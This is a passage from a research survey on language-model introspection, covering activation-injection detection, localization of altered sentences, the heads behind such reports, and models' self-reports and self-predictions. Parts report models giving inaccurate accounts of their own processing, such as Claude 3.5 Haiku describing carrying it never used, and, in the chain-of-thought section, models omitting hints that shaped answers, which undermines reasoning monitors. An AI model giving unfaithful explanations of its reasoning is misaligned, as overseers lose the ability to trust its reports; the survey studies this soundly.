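| GLM-4-9B, targeted alteration | Ferrara | 6.7% | 4.5% | 0.51 |
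| GLM-4-9B, random alteration | Ferrara | 38.0% | 4.5% | 0.67 |

On this scale, the gap between Lindsey and Ferrara is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Opus 4.1 reaches only about 0.60 because it misses most injections. Its score for detection alone is probably a little higher, since Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept. The same model can score at chance or well above it, depending on the prompt or the alteration.

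Model size may explain part of the difference, because Ferrara's largest model has 15 billion parameters and most of the positive results come from models with at least 27 billion. But it can't explain all of it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection in 35.8% of injected trials and 19.6% of ordinary ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.58.

The type of alteration probably matters too. Lindsey's vectors represent concepts the model uses all the time, whereas setting part of the residual stream to zero has no particular meaning. In *Latent Introspection*, random noise of the same size as a concept vector hardly changed the answers. But GLM did react to random changes, so not every model needs the alteration to be meaningful.

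The studies also chose their settings differently. The injection studies tried many layers and strengths and mostly reported the best. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer. Ferrara's main experiments used one layer for every model, and he tested only two of the eight models at several strengths. He tried other layers on three models, still without success, but those tests did not use concept vectors.

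Ferrara also told the models to reply only in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma-3-27B, but not in Qwen3-235B. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters most by giving the same models both Lindsey's concept vectors and Ferrara's alterations, and asking about them in the same words.

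## Locating where the alteration was made

Most of the injection studies count how often a model says "yes", but an alteration can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Asking which of several sentences the experimenter altered avoids this problem, because a general bias towards "yes" doesn't favour sentence 3 over sentence 7. Open models with as few as 4 billion parameters do much better than chance on such tasks, and researchers have found some of the attention heads involved. The altered location is also easy to decode from the activations, even in an untrained network.

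### The bias towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", added a concept vector to its activations at that sentence, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They then compared the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. The strongest injection in the first layer shifted the difference by 3.19 towards "YES". If any shift towards "YES" counts as a detection, the model detected 97.3% of these injections.

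When the researchers then made the same injections and asked questions with an obvious answer, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", the balance moved 3.22 towards "YES". The table gives the average shift over five injection strengths, with layer 0 as the first layer.

| Injection layer | Shift when asked about an injection | Shift when asked something unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
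| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The two shifts nearly coincided in all 40 combinations of layer and strength (their correlation was 0.999), so the apparent detections reflect only the general shift. Even the largest shift didn't make the model prefer "YES" on average.

Lindsey saw no such bias in Claude, and the bias explained only some of the detections in the larger open models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether larger models have a real ability that Llama-3.1-8B lacks.

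### One altered sentence in ten

The forum post *Introspection via localization* (December 2025) described a task in which this bias doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues used almost the same prompt, with ten sentences instead of five. The model reads ten short numbered sentences while the experimenters add a concept vector at one of them. They start the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and check which number gets the highest score. They repeat this with the same sentences and vector until they have added the vector at every sentence. A model that always picks sentence 4, whether for its number or its content, is therefore right only 10% of the time.

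| Injection layer | Strength | Correct sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 11 to 20 | 2 to 20 | about 10% or less |

Llama could also compare the strengths of two injections. When one sentence received a vector at strength 3 and another received the same vector at strength 7, the model picked the stronger one 83% of the time for injections in layer 3. For strengths of 2 and 6, it was right 73% of the time. For injections in layer 15 or later, its accuracy was 47%, no better than chance.

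Late injections fail, which fits the limit on which layers can read a stored value. After an injection in layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention towards the altered sentence, but the answer took many more layers to form. In a version with five sentences, the researchers applied the model's output matrix to the last token at each layer. This gave the right sentence in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so an injection in layer 20 leaves too few for this process. The network also gradually cancels the added vector.

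*Introspection via localization* reports 98% accuracy for an injection at layer 18 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, based on only 50 predictions. The same post reports that the smallest models that can do the task have around 1 billion parameters. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), however, found that models of that size still fail, and trained them on examples with the correct sentence number.

The post claims that there is "no way to fake high accuracy" on this task, but its readers were less sure. One asked Qwen2.5-14B which sentence was the most abstract, and the model picked the injected sentence at least as often as when the question was about injected thoughts. The vectors came from pairs like "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. The post's author replied that the model might well perceive an injection as abstractness, and that accuracy fell to chance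 when he asked which sentence the model preferred. On either reading, the model detects something different about the altered sentence, but that alone doesn't establish that it represents the sentence as one whose processing someone has changed.

### Dropout and noise

An alteration with no meaning of its own removes the worry about abstractness. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested two such alterations in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. Dropout sets each value in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining values by 1 − p, so at p = 0.5 about half the values become zero and the others double. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value. The researchers showed eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two copies of a sentence, altered the processing of one copy in every layer, and asked which copy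 they had altered. At suitable strengths, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most made no mistakes.

To test whether models choose the altered option whatever the question, the researchers altered one of two different sentences and asked, for example, which was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would be right half the time. At strengths where the models could already locate the alteration, they answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. The alteration also didn't just make the words look improbable, since most models gave the second copy a higher probability when it was altered.

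Fornasiere and colleagues also asked the models a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. Without an alteration, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left comprehension intact, most models said "yes" to at least 66% of dropout cases and 95.9% of noise cases. The same alterations rarely produced a "yes" to questions like "Is that sentence written in French?", so the bias that Hahami and colleagues found can't explain these detections. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that showed the bias, was one of three that did poorly on the yes-or-no question.

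OLMo-3.1-32B located alterations very well but hardly ever reported one when asked. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had made it say "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. Its "no" is therefore weak evidence about what it can detect. OLMo learned to locate alterations towards the end of pretraining, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces yes-or-no detection of concept vectors mainly to later training.

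Two Qwen models could to some extent name the *kind* of alteration. When Fornasiere and colleagues offered Qwen3-32B the labels "masking" and "jitter" as synonyms for dropout and noise, it applied both more accurately as the alterations got stronger, and it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced this pattern. These reports are more specific than those in *Latent Introspection*, where a false story about fine-tuning worked as well as the truth. The other six models showed nothing as convincing, and the researchers say they can't explain how the two Qwen models connect these words with their activations.

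### A probe finds the place first

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model and a linear probe could identify which sentence had been altered. It tested versions of OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers, from throughout its training. The model read nine numbered sentences, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. At one sentence, the researchers added a vector four times as long as a typical activation in that layer to the model's activations. The prompt ended just before the model had to give the sentence's number, and the probe read the activations in layer 24 at that point. The probe had learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model received none.

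| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Very early in a training run of several trillion tokens, the altered sentence could be identified almost perfectly from the model's activations, while the model's own answers were still guesses. Trouble understanding questions can't fully explain this gap, because Fornasiere and colleagues found that early versions of OLMo could answer simple comprehension questions well before they could locate an alteration.

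The drop from 89.6% to 37.7% shows that a null result from one layer can understate a model's ability. Someone who had tested only layer 6 would have thought the model much worse at this than it is, and Ferrara's null result also comes mainly from a single layer. The layer 0 result may be too favorable, since Rubin and colleagues chose that layer and this strength after seeing that the released model did best there.

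Even on the untrained network, whose weights were random, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues gave three random networks the sentences without any question. With an even stronger injection, probes found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time right after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an injection, they scored about 11%.

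This is less mysterious than it sounds. A head with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a huge change at one sentence spreads through the rest of the text, and the result depends on where the change was. When the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the trace disappeared completely. What OLMo has to learn in training is to turn an existing trace into an answer. (The probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same features as the probe.)

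### The heads behind the answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce a model's answer about where a concept vector was added. Their prompt lists ten labelled words, such as "TOKEN 5: suppress". They add the vector at one word or at none, and the model must give the word's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer anything from its own earlier output.

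The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. The first column of the table shows the average over all six versions.

| Model | Altered word located | Best and worst version | "None" when nothing was altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 65.3%, 44.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 71.6%, 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 84.2%, 39.0% | 87.8% |

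These results are for favourable cases. Zou and colleagues picked the best layer and strength for each model, then kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. The vectors were three to six times as long as the activation they changed. For concepts from the bottom of the ranking, accuracy with digits in normal order was 1.7% in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma.

By patching the outputs of attention heads from one run into another, the researchers found two groups of heads with different jobs.

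**Gate heads** influence whether the model reports a change at all. The researchers searched the middle layers for the 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, that had the greatest joint effect. When they reset these heads to their normal outputs during an injection, the share of "none" answers rose from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. Conversely, when they gave Gemma the gate outputs from an injected run, it named a position in 62.6% of runs without an injection, up from 12.2%.

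**Position-selecting heads** influence which word the model names. In each model they sit in a single later layer: heads 29 and 31 in layer 24 of Qwen, head 24 in layer 17 of Llama, and heads 1 and 11 in layer 29 of Gemma. (The paper calls them "router heads", but they are unrelated to the routers in MoE models.) During an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend instead to the token after an unaltered word, Qwen named that word 63.2% of the time and the altered one 1.6% of the time. The figures were 70.0% and 3.9% for Llama, and 36.0% and 27.6% for Gemma. So the heads pass on whatever position they attend to, even if nothing was altered there.

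In the crossed intervention, Zou and colleagues started from a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, say word 2, and the position-selecting heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another, say word 7.

| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word from the gate heads' run (2) | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
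| The word from the position-selecting heads' run (7) | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Each other word, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The models mostly followed the position-selecting heads, but those heads often weren't enough to produce a report by themselves. When the gate heads had their normal outputs and the position-selecting heads had outputs from an injected run, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of cases. The two roles overlap somewhat, since the position-selecting heads also had some effect on how often the models reported a change.

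Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. The position can be available inside the model without appearing in its answer, so the model doesn't translate the alteration straight into a label. The gate heads resemble the "gate" features that make Gemma-3-27B answer "no" by default, although those features are in the feed-forward blocks. The gate heads don't meet Singh and colleagues' standard, because a check on whether to report something isn't necessarily a representation of the model's own processing.

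### Why random vectors sometimes fail

When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length, Qwen located 0.8% of them, Llama 6.7% and Gemma none. The models named a position about as often as they did without an injection. A general detector of abnormal activations should respond to any large change. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to what the experimenter injects and not merely to the presence of a change.

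Their analysis of the gate heads supports the same conclusion. Concepts that the models located well changed the attention keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they located badly, but the heads' queries picked up those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. The direction of the change in the keys therefore seems to matter more than its size.

This conflicts with Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that models easily located noise. OLMo also located random vectors in Rubin and colleagues' experiment, though less often than concept vectors (32.6% against 42.8% for injections in layer 6). The studies' designs could explain the difference. Zou and colleagues altered a single word in a single layer, at a setting they had chosen for concept vectors, and let the model answer "none". In the other two studies, the alteration covered a whole sentence and the model had to pick a sentence,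 so even a faint signal could improve its score. I think Zou and colleagues' random-vector result shows that the gate is selective at these settings, but not that models can only locate meaningful changes.

A second control has a similar weakness. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing, and the models picked the new word at most 11% of the time. This rules out the word's meaning as the explanation. But one ordinary word barely stands out in a list of unrelated words, so the test doesn't show whether the models would mistake conspicuously odd text for an altered activation, as they did in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

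### A place in the text

As in the replacement test for neurons, an observer who sees only the text can only guess. An observer who can read the activations hardly needs the model's answer, since the linear probe beat OLMo at every setting in the table above and takes almost no compute to run once trained. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn against treating success on this task as a sign that a model can inspect its computation more generally.

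The task was also convenient for the models because the prompt labelled every sentence or word, and attention heads routinely find a token and copy its label. None of these experiments tested whether the model could identify which layer, head or neuron had been changed, and Fornasiere and colleagues changed every layer at once. The text contains no labels for components such as layer 6 or neuron 1447, and the models that learned to report named neurons needed extensive training for each neuron.

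The location task could still be useful for studying expert routing. A researcher could route one of ten words through unusual experts and ask the model which word was rerouted. Like the relational questions, this task would not require any expert numbers. Forcing a route probably disturbs the activations far less than adding a vector several times their length, so it would make sense to check first, with a linear probe, that a trace of the change reaches the end of the prompt. A model that passed might still be unable to report which experts processed the word.

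## Explaining how an answer was reached

Users are more likely to ask how a model reached its answer than which sentence someone tampered with. Researchers can grade the explanation only if they know the real procedure. Two studies from 2025 met that condition and got opposite results. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two small numbers and then described a method it had not used. In the other, GPT-4o learned random preferences from examples of choices and could then state them with moderate accuracy, although they were never stated in its training text.

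### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the feed-forward blocks using 30 million features in place of neurons. For any one prompt, they can then draw a graph of which features drove which others on the way to the answer. To find out what a feature does when the model adds numbers, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it.

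For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5.

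Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The network doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. It is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 because the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature does influence the last digit, at least in that prompt.

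### The method Haiku described

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in a chat, then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku described the method children learn at school.

| Step | What the researchers traced | What Haiku described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last digit | Looks up that 6 and 9 give a final 5 | Adds 6 and 9 to get 15 |
| Tens digit | Estimates that the sum is near 92 | Carries the 1 and adds 3 + 5 + 1 |
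| Order | Both at once | One after the other |

The account is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying. They also traced the answer Haiku gave in the chat and found the same features, so it hadn't switched to the school method there.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right digits, and no text described the resulting method. Ordinary training never checks an explanation against the circuit that produced the answer. Anyone who sees "36 + 59 = 95" could write the same explanation, and Haiku would probably have written it whatever method the network used.

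The question was also ambiguous. People who ask "How did you get that?" often want a method they can check, and carrying is a good one. Haiku's reply is wrong only as a description of its own processing. Even a model that tried to describe its processing might have failed, because the computation at later tokens can't access every earlier internal value.

This is a single example from an older model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where the method worked. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy and takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph could have missed another mechanism.

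Models can also leave real influences out of their written reasoning. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether a model that adopts the hinted answer mentions the hint. Unlike in the hint-removal task, they don't ask the model about the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% in 12 open-weight models. A Redwood Research replication, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that the newer GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the hints they follow, although the researchers could judge only summaries of the models' reasoning. Models also omit influences when they can't answer without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When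 CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that in a medical task of this kind, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, but the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

### Preferences learned from examples

A model that doesn't volunteer an influence might still report it when asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with influences that they had created themselves. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, and each decision-maker has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher score,

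score = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. Each example gave the two options and the preferred one, but not the weights.

In one prompt, the model has to choose a central vacuum system as if it were Jason Bourne, the fictional spy. The table uses the two options from that prompt, but its weights and attribute ranges are invented.

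| Attribute | Option A | Option B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Effect on A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suction power | 597 air watts | 926 air watts | −0.47 | −60 | +28.2 |
| Noise | 68 decibels | 65 decibels | +0.15 | +80 | +12.0 |
| Dirt capacity | 5 gallons | 3 gallons | +0.40 | +20 | +8.0 |
| Hose reach | 45 feet | 31 feet | +0.40 | −30 | −12.0 |
| Filtration | 97% | 95% | +0.20 | −10 | −2.0 |

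Option A leads by 34.2 points, so this Bourne buys the weaker and louder machine. To describe his choice correctly, the model would have to report weights near −60, 80, 20, −30 and −10. If it guessed from common sense that buyers dislike noise and want more of everything else, it would get the sign wrong for four of the five attributes. Such guesses would do better for some other decision-makers, but the weights are random and as likely to favour small condos as large ones. Over all 100 decision-makers, the guesses should therefore have a correlation of about zero with the true weights.

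Fine-tuning might not instil the intended weights exactly, so the researchers first measured the weights each model used. They had each model make 50 new choices per decision-maker and estimated the weights behind those choices by logistic regression. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Then, in fresh conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to report how heavily it weighed each attribute without stating its choice, so it had no choices of its own to look back at. They averaged ten reports per decision-maker and compared the averages with the estimated weights.

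| Correlation of reported weights with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further fine-tuning on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models are a control for common-sense guessing. If fine-tuning left some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, common sense would help it guess the weights it ended up with. But the original models have the same common sense, and their guesses were almost useless.

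A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. That is far better than guessing, but a user couldn't rely on the reported weight for any single attribute. Further training raised the share to about 55%. This training covered half of the decision-makers and the test covered the other half, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation yet observed in people who report their own weights.

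The practice also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new decision-makers, the models had to rely on their own idea of what each would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can supply much of the answer here, because it also guides the choices. Another model might have predicted these weights equally well, but Plunkett and colleagues did not make that comparison.

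### Choices improve before reports

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could examine how it produced its reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with open models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3 on choices alone, using adapters (small sets of added weights). The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose correctly long before it could report what it was doing.

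| Version of Qwen3-32B | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model trained on more choices but no examples of reports. Its reports had been moderately accurate before any fine-tuning, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Their accuracy fell as the model learned the random preferences, then recovered.

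The smaller Qwen models all learned to choose about as well as the largest, but their reports stayed poor. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation ended up negative, which means they tended to describe the opposite of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

The delay also isn't universal. In 15 training runs on two Gemma 4 models, the reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor. Only runs with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports.

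When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before it reported, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. Early in training, the model may therefore have had usable information about its preferences that it couldn't immediately put into numbers. It might, for example, have used its reasoning to work through imagined choices. This check covered only one training run.

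### Preferences move to earlier layers

To find where the network stores the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and noted when the model's choices and reports got worse. In the later version, the one with accurate reports, the critical layers were five or six layers closer to the input than in the early version.

They suspect that the move to earlier in the network makes the reports possible. A preference that enters the computation late can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but turning it into a number next to the right attribute takes further processing, and few layers remain for that.

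A second experiment tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and could not report accurately after normal training. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports became much more accurate. To check whether a smaller adapter just works better, they also did the reverse and kept the first 5 to 35 layers fixed. The correlation between the model's reports and its choices was then about zero or negative. This is good evidence that the location of the preferences matters, at least in this model. It doesn't explain why the preferences move to earlier layers in Qwen3-32B without such restrictions.

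### The same components for choosing and reporting

If a model uses one stored preference both to choose and to report, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of much smaller adapters. In each pair, they trained one adapter on top of the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other on top of the later version, and both learned the preferences of the same new character. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately.

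For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two lists with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

The layers showed a similar pattern. In the models that reported accurately, layer 38 contributed most to both the choices and the reports. In the models that reported inaccurately, layer 38 contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices.

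Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task returned. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The similarity score can't yet be used to establish that an individual model reports accurately, because it varied so much among the accurate reporters (a standard deviation of 0.26) that the two groups overlap. Some of the difference between the groups could also come from the network version, since every accurate reporter uses the later version and every inaccurate one uses the early version. A comparison of 100 characters within the early version avoids this confound, but there the similarity score correlated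 only weakly with accuracy (0.197, with an interval that barely excludes zero).

### Stored self-knowledge or observation of the process

A correct report of the weights doesn't show that the model observed itself choosing. The model gives the report in a fresh conversation, so it can't be recalling an earlier choice. Its knowledge of Bourne's taste in vacuum cleaners must ultimately come from its trained parameters, like its knowledge that Paris is the capital of France.

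The report may even involve causal bypassing, if the model learned to make its choices and learned separately to describe them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to seek or avoid risks. In a passage quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, they contrast introspection "at run-time" with "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues accept that their first study can't distinguish between these possibilities. They call their prompts "introspection prompts", but say they are agnostic about whether any introspection took place.

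The evidence from Atkinson and colleagues makes it less likely that completely separate components drive Qwen3-32B's choices and its reports about them. If the same components drive the choices and the reports, changing them should affect both. Atkinson and colleagues call such reports grounded, and they reserve "introspection" for grounded reports that are also accurate. They also allow for a "correct confabulator", a model that reports accurately through a mechanism unrelated to its choices. Some of the accurate adapters with low similarity scores may be correct confabulators.

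Even a grounded report can be based on stored self-knowledge. Someone who dislikes olives can say so without watching himself order a pizza, and the same dislike explains both his order and his statement. But if he once orders olives by mistake, he can't work out why from his general knowledge of his tastes.

Researchers could distinguish stored self-knowledge from live monitoring by changing the model's computation while keeping the text the same. Suppose they reverse the effect of suction power while the model chooses between two vacuum systems, and it still picks its usual option. They then undo the change and ask how heavily it weighed suction in that choice. A model relying on stored self-knowledge would report its usual −60, whereas one monitoring its computation should report something closer to +60. Neither study included such a test.

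Stored self-knowledge is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to know a model's stable preferences, such as whether it generally favours expensive products, can learn them from its report without having to guess which attributes to test. But stored self-knowledge would not reveal a one-off influence, such as an unusual route through the experts or a misreading of a single prompt.

The reports also have no clear advantage over outside measurement. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights from 16 choices per character, each a single token, but averaged 24 written reports to get the model's own account. By Song and colleagues' standard, an outsider who watches the choices does at least as well.

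The weights also describe the computation at a much coarser level than the addition circuit does. They specify how strongly suction power affects the choice, but many arrangements of heads and neurons could implement the same weights. The prompt names the attributes, and the model has learned how they affect its choices. To explain its addition, Haiku would have needed to describe features that have no everyday names, and its training text contained an explanation that it could repeat but that was wrong for its own case.

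## Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that can't describe how it adds two numbers may still be able to predict its answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than a second model trained on the same records of those answers. Most later studies of self-prediction build on this design. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each predicted its own answers more accurately than the other model did, by 13 and 17 percentage points respectively. The advantage held only for simple properties of short answers.

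### Two models trained on the same records

The questions are hypothetical. Suppose a model completes the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask what the second character of the model's response would be, to which the correct reply is "u". The researchers ask for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the sentence. They also ask whether the next number the model gives in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

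Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions with the correct replies. The training questions came from six sets of prompts, and the test asked about the same properties using six other sets. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common reply to that type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

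To check whether the records alone explain this gain, the researchers trained other models on the same number and mix of them.

| Model being predicted | Predictor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't simply reflect which model is more capable. GPT-4 also predicted itself best, while the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

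The trained models' predictions also reflected how their answers varied, even though each record gave only the model's most likely answer. For example, if a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then the second letter is "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model should predict "a" with that probability. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

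### Predictions after further training

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered many other prompts. The new training contained no hypothetical questions, so if the model had memorised facts about its own behaviour, it should have kept describing its old answers.

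On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions partly followed the change, but at least 43% of them matched neither behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The explanations in *Introspective Coupling* later followed a changing model more closely, but that model was still being trained on explanations while its behaviour changed.

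### Where the advantage disappears

The models failed to predict properties that depended on a long answer. They did no better than always giving the most common reply when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its own output.

On some questions, models predicted their own behaviour well, but no better than another model could. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

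The training hardly carried over to unfamiliar tasks either. On a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their situation, the trained models improved consistently only at predicting tokens, a task similar to the one they were trained on. They became no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Running part of the answer in advance

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation. In their account, before the model outputs a word, its middle layers compute the response it would give ("Fuji") and later layers extract the property ("u").

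Self-simulation fits most of the results. A second model can't run the first model's network, so it has to learn the first model's behaviour from examples. If training changes the network, the simulated answer changes with it. A simulation could also produce several candidate answers with their probabilities, which would explain the good calibration. And a model can't compose a whole film review in a single pass, because each word depends on the ones before it.

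Self-simulation may also explain conflicting results on hints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Binder's models had no advantage in predicting the influence of hints, whereas the models in Li and colleagues' hint-removal experiment did. Binder's models only had to predict *whether* a hint would influence them, which an outsider may be able to judge from how difficult the question looks. Li's models also had to name the resulting answer, and simulation helps with that.

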